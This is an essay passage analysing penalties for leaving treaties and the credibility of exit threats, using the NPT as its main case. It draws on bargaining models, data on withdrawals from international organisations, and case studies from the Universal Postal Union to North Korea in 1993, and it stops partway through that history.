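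Ford replies that states without nuclear weapons benefit greatly from the treaty because it keeps their neighbours and rivals from acquiring them too. He also points out that most of the proposals concern only states found in violation, so a country that complied would lose nothing. That is a reasonable answer, but it depends on states trusting whoever decides that a violation has occurred. The Security Council would impose the penalties, and its permanent members are the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

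A right to leave may also help persuade weaker states to join, as Helfer's account of withdrawal clauses as insurance suggests. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans formalise this argument in *Insuring the weak*. In their model, a weaker group of states must decide whether to join an organisation in which a powerful group can outvote them. Once the organisation exists, the powerful group can adopt policies that benefit itself at the weaker group's expense.

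Suppose that membership is worth 10 to the weaker states and that breaking away unlawfully would cost them 4. If they have neither a veto nor a right to leave, the powerful states can take up to 14 from them before leaving becomes better for them than staying. That would leave the weak with minus 4, so they would refuse to join. If the weak can leave freely, the powerful can take no more than 10, and membership can never make the weak worse off than staying out. A veto would let the weak keep the full 10. The powerful therefore prefer to offer a right to leave rather than a veto, because they can still take something.

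The prediction changes if a state profits from leaving while the others stay bound, as a country might by arming itself while its neighbours remained disarmed. Suppose this profit is 6. The weaker states would now leave, even unlawfully, unless membership left them at least 2, because the profit of 6 exceeds the cost of 4 by 2. The powerful states therefore have to leave them that much with or without a withdrawal clause. The weak will then join without a clause, so the powerful have no reason to grant one. In general, the model predicts no withdrawal clause where the profit from leaving is greater than the cost of leaving unlawfully. This makes the model awkward to use in defence of free exit from an arms control treaty.

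The three political scientists then tested the main prediction on organisations founded between 1945 and 2014. They had data on voting rules and withdrawal clauses for 264 of them.

| How the organisation takes decisions | Organisations | With a withdrawal clause |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 (41%) |
| Majority, one vote per state | 122 | 70 (57%) |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 (77%) |

The pattern held in a regression covering 171 organisations, which controlled for differences in members' power, the organisation's subject and whether it was founded after the Vienna Convention of 1969. The estimated probability of a withdrawal clause was almost 70 per cent where a state could be outvoted and about 40 per cent where decisions had to be unanimous. It rose above 90 per cent where states could be outvoted and power was most unequal. The published version, *Insuring the Weak* (2024), which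 covers organisations created up to 2005, likewise concludes that vetoes and exit rights substitute for each other.

There is also some direct evidence of the motive. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, the same three researchers quote a US State Department adviser on the founding of the International Monetary Fund, where votes are weighted. The adviser wrote that small nations' ability to withdraw "acts as a brake" on larger nations' temptation to misuse their votes.

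However, the study does not show that weak states would have stayed out without a withdrawal clause. Founders choose voting rules and withdrawal clauses together, and Daßler and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other. In their data, states joined 63 organisations that decide by majority or weighted vote but have no withdrawal clause. The regression also did not confirm the model's prediction about profitable exits. The researchers used an organisation's enforcement powers as a rough sign of its members' temptation to defect, and found no relationship between those powers and withdrawal clauses.

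The insurance argument is also stronger against some penalties than others. It justifies letting a state leave when other members change the rules to its disadvantage, and a binding Security Council resolution that penalised withdrawal would itself be such a change. It does not justify letting a state escape responsibility for what it did as a member. Daßler and colleagues point out that the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court lets a member leave on a year's notice without ending cases already under way. They have also suggested special penalties for powerful members that leave, which would spare the weaker states that most need the insurance.

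Ford's exception for a country facing an overwhelming invasion also counts against automatic penalties, because penalising every withdrawal would punish a desperate state along with a dishonest one. Goldschmidt's narrower version, limited to proven violators, avoids most of this problem. Ford adds a legal argument, saying the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons made clear that a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. That overstates the opinion, since the Court said it could not reach a definite conclusion on that point.

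### Why the nuclear proposals stalled

Ford blames the lack of progress on several groups of states. Iran has an obvious interest in being able to leave without heavy penalties, and Ford thinks Saudi Arabia and Turkey share it. Non-Aligned governments have opposed penalties on principle, even those that would apply only to violators. Russia and China matter most because of their vetoes. In Ford's view, both tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly harms the United States and its allies. He cites China's help for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s and its protection of North Korea in the Security Council. The Council took no action over North Korea's withdrawal until the country's first nuclear test in 2006.

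Ford wrote as a recent American official, and the record is less one-sided than this suggests. Neither Russia nor China vetoed the increasingly severe sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. Ford also expects both countries to fiercely oppose any withdrawal by an American ally, so a general rule would have some benefit for them. But they have resisted committing themselves before they know which state will be leaving. The United States might hesitate for the same reason if the state were South Korea.

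Members have not even agreed whether North Korea left. Ford describes how officials at NPT conferences kept its name plate behind the chair's desk instead of displaying or discarding it, to avoid implying either that North Korea was still a member or that its withdrawal was valid.

Because a binding resolution seemed out of reach, Ford proposed that willing governments act without one. They could pass national laws imposing sanctions on any state that leaves the NPT after violating it, and could decide for themselves whether a state had violated it if the IAEA had not. Allies could declare in advance that such a withdrawal would threaten their common security. Exporters could insist on the return of equipment and on an Additional Protocol before selling nuclear technology, although when Ford wrote, only the United States and Japan required the protocol. No veto can block these measures, but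 Ford concedes that they would be less effective than a binding resolution. They would probably have the least effect on a state like Iran, which already trades little with the governments most likely to adopt them.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The proposals were still circulating when NPT members prepared for their 2026 Review Conference. *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper by a group of mostly European states, covers "discouraging withdrawal", and the United Nations listed measures to address withdrawal among the matters the conference would consider.

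The conference opened in New York on 27 April and was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Clock Ticks Down*, reports that its three main committees could not agree on recommendations and adopted purely procedural reports. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, then sought agreement on a shorter text, cutting the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45 the day before the conference ended (Elbahtimy, *One Day To Go*, 2026). On 22 May he announced that there was no consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping the language about Iran, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

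Even a successful conference might have struggled to add anything to Article X. On 18 May, several governments proposed that a paragraph on the peaceful use of nuclear energy also refer to the treaty's other provisions. In the UN's automatic transcript, *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), the Russian delegate objects that any addition would reinterpret a treaty that governments had already ratified. The Dutch delegate replies that if delegates could only repeat the treaty, they would have finished in the first week. Russia could make the same objection to any text that attached new consequences to withdrawal.

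The conference did not clarify North Korea's status. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reported that other members still do not recognise its withdrawal as valid under Article X. The first draft of the outcome document repeated the conference's concern about North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, but a later draft dropped that clause, and many delegations objected.

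## When is a threat to leave believable?

Supporters of penalties for withdrawal expect them to make threats to leave less believable. Theories of bargaining help to explain when penalties would do this, and many of those theories begin with Albert Hirschman, from whom Helfer borrowed the term "voice". Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* compared leaving an organisation when it gets worse, which he called exit, with staying and complaining, which he called voice. A government that threatens to leave a treaty does a little of both, because it complains and the possibility that it will leave gives the other members a reason to listen.

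*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's idea into a game. A government takes something from a citizen, who can leave, put up with the loss, or protest at some cost. The government gives back what it took only if the citizen would rather leave than put up with the loss, and only if it values the citizen's loyalty more than what it took. A citizen with good enough prospects elsewhere leaves without protesting. If the same logic applies to treaties, a threat to leave wins concessions only when the other members believe the state would go and they would lose a good deal if it did.

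### An inspection dispute as a game

Slapin (2007), in *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration*, used a game to model two states negotiating the rules of an organisation. One wants much closer cooperation, while the other, the laggard, wants only slightly closer cooperation. A later version appeared in a journal as *Exit, Voice, and Cooperation* (Slapin 2009). Slapin wrote about European integration and did not discuss inspections, but part of the game can be adapted to them. The accused state becomes the laggard, and the other members act together as its opponent. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

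Suppose the level of inspection runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The accused state prefers 0.2 and the other members prefer 1. Each side's loss is the distance between the outcome and its preference. The compromise is 0.4, the most inspection that the accused state finds no worse than none, since 0 and 0.4 are both 0.2 away from its preference.

The other members begin by demanding full inspection, a level of 1. If the accused state threatens to leave, they can keep that demand or lower it to 0.4. The accused state then decides whether to stay. If it leaves, both it and the other members suffer losses.

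The accused state moves last, so whether its threat is believable depends on what it would choose at that point. It would lose 0.8 under full inspection, so it would leave rather than accept that only if its loss from leaving is below 0.8. It would lose 0.2 under the compromise, so it would accept the compromise and stay only if its loss from leaving is above 0.2.

| Exit cost of the accused state | If the others hold firm | If the others give way |
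|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | It leaves | It leaves |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | It leaves | It stays |
| Above 0.8 | It stays | It stays |

A concession changes whether a state stays in the treaty only if the state would lose between 0.2 and 0.8 by leaving. If it would lose less than 0.2, it leaves even with the concession. If it would lose more than 0.8, it is bluffing and would stay without one. Even when the threat is real, the other members may prefer to let the state go. The compromise gives them 0.6 less inspection than they wanted, so they accept it only if they would lose more than 0.6 from the state's exit.

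In the game, the other members can make only two offers, 0.4 and 1, but real negotiators can propose something in between. A state with an exit cost of 0.5 would accept any level of inspection up to 0.7, because 0.7 is 0.5 away from its preference. If a new penalty raised its exit cost to 0.6, the state would accept up to 0.8. So penalties for leaving could be useful even when they are too small to turn a real threat into a bluff, if the other members know roughly what leaving would cost the state and bargain accordingly.

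### When the other members cannot tell

Slapin assumes that each side knows the other's costs, but governments facing an exit threat usually have to guess them. Suppose they think the threat is real with probability *p*. If the threatening state leaves, they lose *C*. If they give way, they lose 0.6 now and a further *r* later, because their concession encourages more threats.

Holding firm costs them nothing if the state is bluffing and *C* if it is not, so the expected cost is *p* times *C*. Giving way costs 0.6 + *r* whether or not the threat was real. Holding firm is therefore the better choice when

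*pC* < 0.6 + *r*.

If *C* is 3 and *r* is 0, the two choices are equally good at *p* = 0.2. The other members should hold firm if they think the chance of a real threat is less than one in five, and give way if they think it is greater.

Schneider and Cederman (1994), in *The change of tide in political cooperation*, derived the same threshold for disputes in the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Their version has no *r* because it covers a single negotiation in which nobody worries about reputation. It accounts for bluffing by using the probability that a threat is real once a state has made it, which depends on how many bluffers also make threats.

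Suppose one accused state in ten would really leave, and *C* is 3. If every potential bluffer made a threat, only a tenth of threats would be real, so the other members would always hold firm and bluffing would not be worthwhile. If no potential bluffer made a threat, the other members would always give way because every threat would be real, and a state would gain a lot by bluffing. In equilibrium, 44 per cent of potential bluffers make a threat, so one threat in five is real, and the other members sometimes hold firm and sometimes give way. If more than one accused state in five would really leave, every accused state, including the bluffers, threatens to leave and gets the compromise.

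The less a state loses by backing down from a bluff, the more often the other members must hold firm to discourage bluffing. A successful bluff gains the state 0.6, the difference between full inspection and the compromise. If it would lose 0.2 in embarrassment by backing down, the other members must hold firm three times in four to make bluffing unattractive. If it would lose 0.6, half the time is enough. Everyone is therefore worse off when a bluffer loses little by backing down, because the other members must hold firm more often, and some of the threats they reject turn out to be real.

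Embarrassment can also turn a bluff into a real threat. A state with an exit cost of 0.9 would rather accept full inspection, and lose 0.8, than leave. But suppose its leaders have promised the public that they will never accept full inspection, and would lose another 0.2 by breaking that promise. Accepting inspection would then mean a total loss of 1.0, so they would rather leave. Political scientists call the extra 0.2 an audience cost, and a government can raise it with speeches or a bill in parliament.

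This supports the Clinton administration's search for a way to let North Korea retreat without humiliation. Once a government has committed itself in public, a face-saving formula can keep it from carrying out a threat that began as a bluff. But if governments expect such a formula every time, they risk less by bluffing.

### What the two camps disagree about

The table shows how high the probability of a real threat can be before giving way becomes the better choice.

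| Loss if the state leaves (*C*) | No later cost (*r* = 0) | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | Always hold firm | Always hold firm |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Those who favour holding firm tend to think *p* is low, because leaving would hurt the state that leaves. They can point to the estimate that states seldom carry out such threats, although that estimate includes threats that worked and so never had to be carried out. Those who favour accommodation tend to think *C* is very high, as they did when North Korea threatened to leave in 1993.

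Two officials can agree on *p* and *C* and still give opposite advice. Suppose both think that *p* is 0.3 and *C* is 3, so that holding firm has an expected loss of 0.9. An official concerned only with the present crisis would estimate the loss from giving way at 0.6, and would give way. A colleague who expects a concession to encourage other proliferators, and puts *r* at 0.6, would estimate that loss at 1.2 and hold firm. American officials disagreed in much this way over North Korea.

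Both camps worry about precedent. Those who favour giving way fear that one exit would lead other members to leave, which counts towards *C*, while those who favour holding firm fear that one concession would lead other members to make threats, which counts towards *r*. Evidence that withdrawals seldom spread therefore lowers *C* but doesn't affect *r*.

The estimate of 0.6 for the loss from the compromise is also open to dispute. Gallucci and his colleagues put the plutonium freeze first, so they saw the missing special inspections as a smaller loss. If the loss is only 0.3, the threshold with *C* at 3 and *r* at 0 falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the case for giving way is stronger. A critic who thinks that partial inspections mostly give a weapons programme more time would put the loss well above 0.6.

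The condition also assumes that holding firm does the other members no harm if the state is bluffing about leaving. That may be wrong, because a state might stay in the treaty and still retaliate. In 1993, for example, North Korea warned that it would treat UN sanctions as an act of war. The other members should consider the risk of retaliation when they decide whether to hold firm.

### How the option to leave can weaken a state

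Daßler and colleagues argue that withdrawal clauses strengthen weak states' bargaining power because they make leaving a more believable possibility. But Slapin concludes that the option to leave can weaken a state that would lose a lot by using it, because the others can tell it to accept their terms or go, knowing that it will accept. In the inspection example, a state that would lose more than 0.8 by leaving ends up with full inspection. If nobody could leave and every member had a veto, the same state could have held out for 0.4.

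The two arguments are compatible if a withdrawal clause sufficiently reduces what a state loses by leaving. The clause gives leverage to a state that would lose little by leaving lawfully, but it may give none to a state that depends on the other members for trade or security, because it removes only the legal consequences of leaving.

Britain's dealings with the European Community illustrate both situations. Before the election of February 1974, the Labour Party promised that it would not regard the treaty obligations as binding if it could not renegotiate the terms of membership. Once in office, Harold Wilson's government demanded new terms. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, was unsure whether Wilson would take Britain out, and Schneider and Cederman report that Schmidt made concessions which he later described as "by no means cheap for Germany". Wilson then urged voters to stay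 in the Community, and they chose to do so in a 1975 referendum. Britain had joined only in 1973 and could probably have returned to the looser European Free Trade Association, so it plausibly had little to lose by leaving.

In 1978 Britain disliked plans for the European Monetary System, which was meant to stabilise exchange rates. France and Germany made clear that they would go ahead without Britain. Prime Minister James Callaghan could not block the plan, and Britain stayed out of the exchange-rate mechanism, the main part of the scheme. Its unwillingness to join was therefore real, although Slapin argues that France and Germany called a British bluff. Britain lacked leverage mainly because the others could do without it.

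The threat of exclusion worked more fully in the mid-1980s, when Margaret Thatcher opposed majority voting on the rules of the common European market but gave way after France and Germany threatened to conclude the treaty without Britain. She had done better in the dispute over Britain's budget contribution, which ended in 1984 with a rebate of about two-thirds. Schneider and Cederman list that dispute as a case of a threat to leave the Community, but Slapin says Thatcher threatened to block its business instead. Slapin thinks France and Germany tolerated her obstruction partly because they expected to want a veto themselves, Germany over monetary union and France over farm subsidies.

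Exclusion is much harder to use against a suspected proliferator. France and Germany could have a monetary system without Britain, but NPT members cannot inspect North Korea unless it cooperates. Expelling North Korea would have put it outside the treaty, which is what it was threatening to do itself. The closest equivalent is to deny a state the benefits of membership, such as nuclear trade and technical help, while still requiring it to admit inspectors.

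Schneider and Cederman find that the other members always benefit from persuading the laggard that they could manage well without it. In an inspection dispute, that means reducing *C*, which they might do by relying on satellites and intelligence, offering protection to the state's neighbours, or insisting on safeguards that outlast membership. If they lower *C* from 3 to 1 while *r* stays at 0, they can hold firm until the chance that the threat is real reaches 60 per cent instead of 20.

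### How exit options weaken enforcement

An option to leave can do damage even when nobody uses it to bargain. In *Valuing Exit Options*, Bednar (2006) modelled a federation whose member governments all gain when the others follow the rules, although each would like to break them a little. The governments cannot see exactly who has broken the rules. When the federation's performance falls too far, they all punish by complying less for a time, which hurts everyone. The prospect of severe punishment keeps violations small in normal times.

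If a member can leave and would rather do so than endure the punishment, the other governments have to make the punishment milder to hold the federation together, and violations increase. In Bednar's numerical example of three governments, each withholds a ninth of its full contribution. By the same formula, halving the punishment would double that to two-ninths.

The exit option does this harm when leaving is worse than belonging to a well-run federation but better than being punished. All the members lose, including those who hold the option, and Bednar recommends that they voluntarily make leaving as unattractive as possible. Even governments that regard every penalty for withdrawal as a loss to themselves may gain more from other members' better compliance than they give up, if they expect to stay.

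The argument fits the NPT imperfectly. In Bednar's model, all governments are alike and benefit from a union that works well, but a government that has decided to build nuclear weapons may not want the treaty to work. NPT members also do not usually punish a violator by violating the treaty themselves. The model is more useful for explaining why honest members might accept exit penalties in advance than for predicting what a dishonest member will do once accused.

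### Where the inspection game fits badly

Slapin's original game models negotiations over new rules. A laggard that opposes closer cooperation has not broken any rule, and a compromise becomes the new rule. A state accused under the NPT has already agreed to inspections, so a compromise of 0.4 excuses it from part of an existing duty. Other members may then ask for the same treatment, which is a reason to include *r*. Neither Slapin nor Schneider and Cederman include it.

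A more serious difficulty is that Slapin's game assumes a departed state's policy does the remaining members no harm. Both sides can pursue their preferred policies after the exit, and the remaining members suffer only losses such as damage to their reputation. With nuclear weapons, the departed state's policy is what they fear most. If leaving ends all inspection, the other members end up at 0 when they wanted 1. That loss of 1 exceeds 0.6 even before counting any risk of war or of neighbours arming themselves. They should therefore give way to any threat they know to be real, unless giving way would harm them later or they can keep watching the state from outside. In most cases, the argument for holding firm has to rest on doubt about the threat, on the later harm from conceding, or on both.

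The accused state's willingness to leave also depends on what inspectors might find. A state with a secret weapons programme may have a great deal to lose from full inspection, so it has more reason to leave than a state with nothing to hide, which would suffer little more than some intrusion and wounded pride. The states most likely to carry out their threats are therefore probably the ones whose departure would be most dangerous, and the other members should base *C* on such a state rather than on an average member.

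A state's withdrawal would harm some of the other members more than others. A North Korean bomb, for example, threatens South Korea far more than it threatens Brazil. Jurado, León and Walter (2022), in *Brexit Dilemmas*, argue that voters' views on accommodating a departing state depend partly on how much they stand to gain or lose. If governments differ in the same way, some will want to give in while others want to hold firm, and an accused state can try to split them. Its threat might then succeed even though the members, taken together, would do better to refuse.

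Finally, in the game the accused state must either accept inspectors or leave. Iran has instead remained a member while restricting what inspectors can see. A state that can do this with little harm to itself may not accept an inspection level of 0.4 even as a condition of staying, and the other members could make the concession without getting the access it was meant to secure.

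## How often are threats carried out, and what do they win?

*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) estimates that states carry out about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. The book provides the largest record of such threats, covering 198 countries and more than a century.

### What the data contain

The two political scientists counted departures from formal organisations, meaning bodies with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. The standard list has 534. There is no central register of departures, so they searched news archives and filled the gaps using the organisations' archives, enquiries to staff and academic work. They found 488 exits between 1914 and 2022, of which 387 were withdrawals. The other 101 were suspensions, in which the members removed a state against its will, most often after a coup, a badly flawed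 election or a similar retreat from democracy.

Withdrawals are rare, at three or four a year, and have not become more common. According to an explainer for the politics website Good Authority, only 90 of the 534 organisations had lost a member this way by 2022. About half of the states that withdrew later returned to the same organisation. The explainer attributes two-thirds of the withdrawals to a wish to negotiate change.

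This definition leaves out much of arms control. For example, it excludes New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, because the treaty had no permanent headquarters. The NPT has no secretariat of its own either, so the definition excludes North Korea's departure from the NPT in 2003, though it includes the country's withdrawal from the IAEA in 1994.

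### Who leaves, and whether enforcement drives them out

States that are losing power relative to others withdraw more often. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain that a declining state expects to bargain from a weaker position later, so it has more reason than a rising state to use its strongest threat now. States whose policies have moved away from those of the other members also withdraw more often, because they have less chance of winning a vote. Sanctions that weaken and isolate a suspected violator year after year may therefore make it more willing to withdraw.

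Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested in several ways whether states leave more often where enforcement is tougher, and found no link. Other research is divided. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* cites work by Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild that found more withdrawals from organisations with more authority, and a later analysis that found no relationship.

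The result suggests that strong enforcement powers do not generally drive members away, which is mildly encouraging for treaty designers. It is much weaker evidence of what an accused state will do, because an organisation may seldom use its powers, and states that expect to break the rules may never join an organisation that could catch them. To learn whether enforcement pressure leads to exit, researchers would have to compare members under investigation with other members of the same organisation.

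Accused states may well behave differently from the average. Vabulas told Khan (2025), a student journalist, that governments which had threatened to leave the International Criminal Court but pulled back did so after a change of heart, a change of government or progress in talks. She said those that actually withdraw are "often trying to escape accountability".

Withdrawal also harms the country that leaves. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, a chapter by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), finds that analysts rate a country as a greater political risk after it leaves an organisation. Other governments become less likely to sign treaties with it or to elect it to a temporary seat on the Security Council. Material losses were limited on average, although this was tested only for economic organisations. These consequences would probably deter a country with a good reputation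 more than one already under sanctions, which has few investors left to lose.

### A threat that worked: the Universal Postal Union

The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, sets the rules for mail between countries. The postal service that sends a small packet abroad pays the one that delivers it a fee called terminal dues. Under a system adopted in 1969, developing countries, including China, paid lower fees. Online shopping later made this modest subsidy a serious grievance for American retailers. The Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Victory at the Universal Postal Union* (2019) quotes an Amazon executive's testimony that a one-pound parcel to New York cost nearly $6.00 to send from South Carolina but $3.66 from Beijing. *Withdrawal from the Universal Postal Union* (Kim, 2018) reports that terminal dues cost the US Postal Service $170 million in the 2017 financial year.

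American officials asked for changes at a special congress of the union in September 2018, and the other members rejected the changes. In October the United States gave the one year's notice of withdrawal that the union's constitution requires. The White House said it would cancel the notice if negotiations succeeded. Within two weeks the union's director general, who had at first expressed regret, was predicting a deal by April.

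Members reached a deal in September 2019, about three weeks before the United States' notice of withdrawal was due to expire. They first rejected, by 78 votes to 57, a proposal to let every country set its own rates immediately. The next day they unanimously accepted a narrower plan, which let countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letters and small packets a year begin setting their own rates, the first of them from July 2020. The threshold protected developing countries with little mail. The United States qualified under the plan and cancelled its notice.

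The American threat to leave very probably won the reform of postal fees. The same members had refused it a year earlier, when the United States was only asking. Heritage, which sympathised with the American position, attributes the result partly to the country's size, since it handled about half the world's mail. The other members would have lost a great deal if it had left, and meeting its demands would cost them fairly little. A Chinese postal official expected China's payments to almost triple, but thought the overall effect would be small because China would also receive more.

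A state trying to stop an inspection would find most of this hard to copy. The United States wanted reform, so members could grant some of its demands without excusing a violation. The notice period also helped by giving both sides a deadline for settling. In a dispute over inspections, a state could use those months to move equipment or destroy evidence.

### NATO in 2018

President Trump also threatened in 2018 to take the United States out of NATO, which he called obsolete and unfair in how it shared costs, but the country stayed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas present this as another example of bargaining. They write that after the threat, other members launched new initiatives and moved faster to carry out a 2014 agreement to spend 2 per cent of their national income on defence.

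It is harder to credit Trump's threat to leave NATO with raising allied spending. The spending agreement was four years older than the threat, and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had given European governments their own reason to rearm. The postal union's members accepted a demand that they had refused before the threat to leave it, but nobody can point to a similar change by the NATO allies. The United States also never gave formal notice, so there was no date on which its intentions would have become clear. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, worked hard to manage relations with Trump, which may help explain why the United States stayed.

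Trump's threat to leave NATO was also unusual for an exit threat because he was trying to make other members keep a promise, whereas a state under investigation wants to escape its own obligations.

### When threats bring reform

In a 2023 article, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined when threats to leave achieve reform. Almost half of the threatening states complained about the organisation's performance, which reform can in principle address. The two researchers have since described the conditions for success as "quite nuanced". They also warn that a government that threatens too often gets a reputation for "crying wolf" and is no longer believed.

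*Between Crisis and Revival* (Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi, 2025) uses case studies to examine what happens to regional organisations, such as the European Union and the West African bloc ECOWAS, after members leave or threaten to leave. It concludes that greater pressure on the organisation makes change more likely. Whether change comes, and in which direction, also depends on outside events and on how power and preferences are spread among the members. Organisations often emerged with stronger institutions than before. That should reassure members who fear that any response to a threat will weaken the rules, although Panke and her colleagues describe their case studies as exploratory.

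Withdrawal alone seldom wins deep reform. The United States gave notice to UNESCO in 1983 and came back in 2003, acknowledging UNESCO's budget cuts and new hiring policies, but it also wanted international support over Iraq and its "war on terror". It left again in 2018, citing bias against Israel, and returned in 2023, partly because it did not want China shaping global standards in its absence. In 2025 it announced a third departure, which takes effect on 31 December 2026. Changes of president explain these departures and returns at least as well as UNESCO's own actions do.

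The finding that half of all leavers return is little reassurance for the NPT. A state could build a nuclear arsenal during an absence of five or twenty years, whereas an absence that long does limited harm to a cultural organisation.

### Why 90 per cent is not a rate of bluffing

A threat can go unfulfilled because the state was bluffing or because the other members gave it what it wanted. The American threat to the postal union falls among the 90 per cent even though the United States had given formal notice and might well have left. In 1959 Britain and Japan withdrew their threats to leave the whaling commission after it adjusted its whaling policies, while the Netherlands left and came back in 1962. A simple count would include Britain and Japan among the states that failed to act on their threats, although they stayed because the policies changed.

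Suppose that states make 100 threats to withdraw, and the other members give way to 60 and hold firm against 40. Ten states then withdraw, all of them after the other members held firm. In this example, states carry out 10% of all threats but 25% of those that the other members resist.

| Response of the other members | Threats | State left | State stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held firm | 40 | 10 | 30 |
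| Gave way | 60 | 0 | 60 |

States carried out 10 per cent of all threats, but 25 per cent of those that the other members resisted. In one example of the inspection game, a government holds firm if the chance that the threat is real is below 20 per cent. It would therefore hold firm if it relied on the overall figure, but give way if it relied on the figure for resisted threats.

Even 25 per cent may be wrong for the whole group. Members are more likely to give way to threats they believe, so the 60 threats they gave way to may have included a larger share of real ones. The share of all threats that were real could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if all 60 were bluffs, to 70 per cent, if none were, and the outcomes alone cannot narrow that range.

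Estimates of how often states carry out their threats also differ. Vabulas told Khan that states fail to carry out 80 per cent of them, while the political scientist Robert Keohane, endorsing the book, put the share they do carry out at below 10 per cent. Panke and colleagues count more than 120 threats and over 50 exits in regional organisations since 1945. Tverskoi puts the number of organisations in that period at 73. If each exit had followed a different threat, states would have carried out roughly 40 per cent of their threats. For the rate to be 10 per cent, about three-quarters of the exits must have come without a recorded threat.

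Counting rules probably account for some of the gap. A state that threatens to leave ten times and leaves only after the tenth has failed to carry out 90 per cent of its threats, even though it left. Vabulas also treats an announced withdrawal as a threat until the notice period ends, so a recent announcement counts as unfulfilled even though the state may still leave. News archives mostly capture public threats by prominent governments, so the data omit concessions that diplomats win through private threats before any journalist hears of them.

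### Data that would separate bluffs from successes

Researchers have begun to collect data on threats to withdraw as well as on departures. *Exit Threats in Regional International Organizations* uses a dataset of more than 120 threats to explain why states make them. It finds that threats come from members that cannot get their way, for example because a majority outvotes them, and from those with less experience of democracy. Knowing who makes threats does not show which ones are real. To show that, a dataset would need to record what the state demanded, how the other members responded, and whether the state stayed. It should count repeated threats in one dispute as a single case and mark withdrawal notices that have not yet expired as undecided.

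Researchers could then compare threats that members refused outright with threats that won a full or partial concession. They would still have to allow for members' tendency to concede to the threats they find most believable. Evidence that a government had prepared to leave would help, such as a drafted notice of withdrawal, a substitute agreement under negotiation or money set aside for the costs of leaving. Government archives might eventually show what leaders had decided to do if the other members refused, but usually decades after officials need the information.

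The most informative cases would be those where the other members had little power to concede. An international court is not supposed to drop a prosecution to keep a member, so a government that threatens to leave is more likely to have to choose between leaving and backing down. For treaties with inspections, researchers should also record why the state was under pressure and how much access inspectors had before and after the threat. Otherwise, if a state stayed in the treaty but shut inspectors out, its threat would simply be counted as not carried out.

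Even this dataset would miss some of the influence of exit threats. Members may decide not to request an inspection because they expect the state to leave the treaty if they do, so there is no threat for researchers to count. Records of inspections that officials considered and dropped would be the best evidence of how often this happens.

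## What did concessions buy? North Korea, 1993 to 2003

Data on exit threats seldom record what a state demanded and what it received. North Korea's 1993 withdrawal notice is unusually well documented, because an American participant wrote up the talks, the IAEA published an account, and South Korea has opened its diplomatic files. The United States made two bargains to keep North Korea in the NPT. In a joint statement in June 1993, it conceded very little and secured little beyond North Korea's formal membership. It conceded far more in the Agreed Framework of October 1994, which stopped North Korea's known plutonium production for eight years.

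### Ninety grams or several kilograms

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, more than six years after the country joined the NPT. The next month, North Korea gave the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material and its plants at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. It declared that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb.

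Inspectors made six visits between May 1992 and February 1993. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) describes how they tested the claim. The inspectors took samples from glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium-241, which then builds up at a known rate, so inspectors could date the separation from the amount of americium. The samples indicated three separations between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated that these had yielded 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, roughly 80 to 150 times the declared amount.

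To settle the figure, the agency wanted to analyse the waste left over from the separations. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures of a kind normally used to store such waste. According to an IAEA account on a United Nations website, North Korea had planted trees to disguise them, and it refused the inspectors entry because the buildings were military. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, formally demanded a special inspection, which North Korea also refused. The agency's Board endorsed the demand on 25 February 1993, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

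### Three months to the deadline

Quinones (2008), in *VOA Note #6*, recalls the reaction in Washington, where he was the State Department's desk officer for North Korea. No American official had permission to contact the North Korean government, so messages went through private go-betweens. Within days the options had narrowed to bombing the nuclear plants, as Israel had once bombed an Iraqi reactor, or negotiating. Some in the Pentagon favoured bombing, while the State Department and the National Security Council strongly opposed it. Many officials also disliked negotiation because they thought it would encourage North Korea to make more threats. South Korea's new government opposed both options and had no alternative to propose.

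Enforcement continued in the meantime. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement but imposed no penalty. Bunn and Rhinelander suggest in Disarmament Diplomacy that China would not promise to let a stronger resolution pass because it wanted to push the United States into negotiating. North Korea also wanted direct talks with Washington. The historian Sergey Radchenko, quoted by Peh and Park, judged that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, meant to sell compliance "at as high a price as possible".

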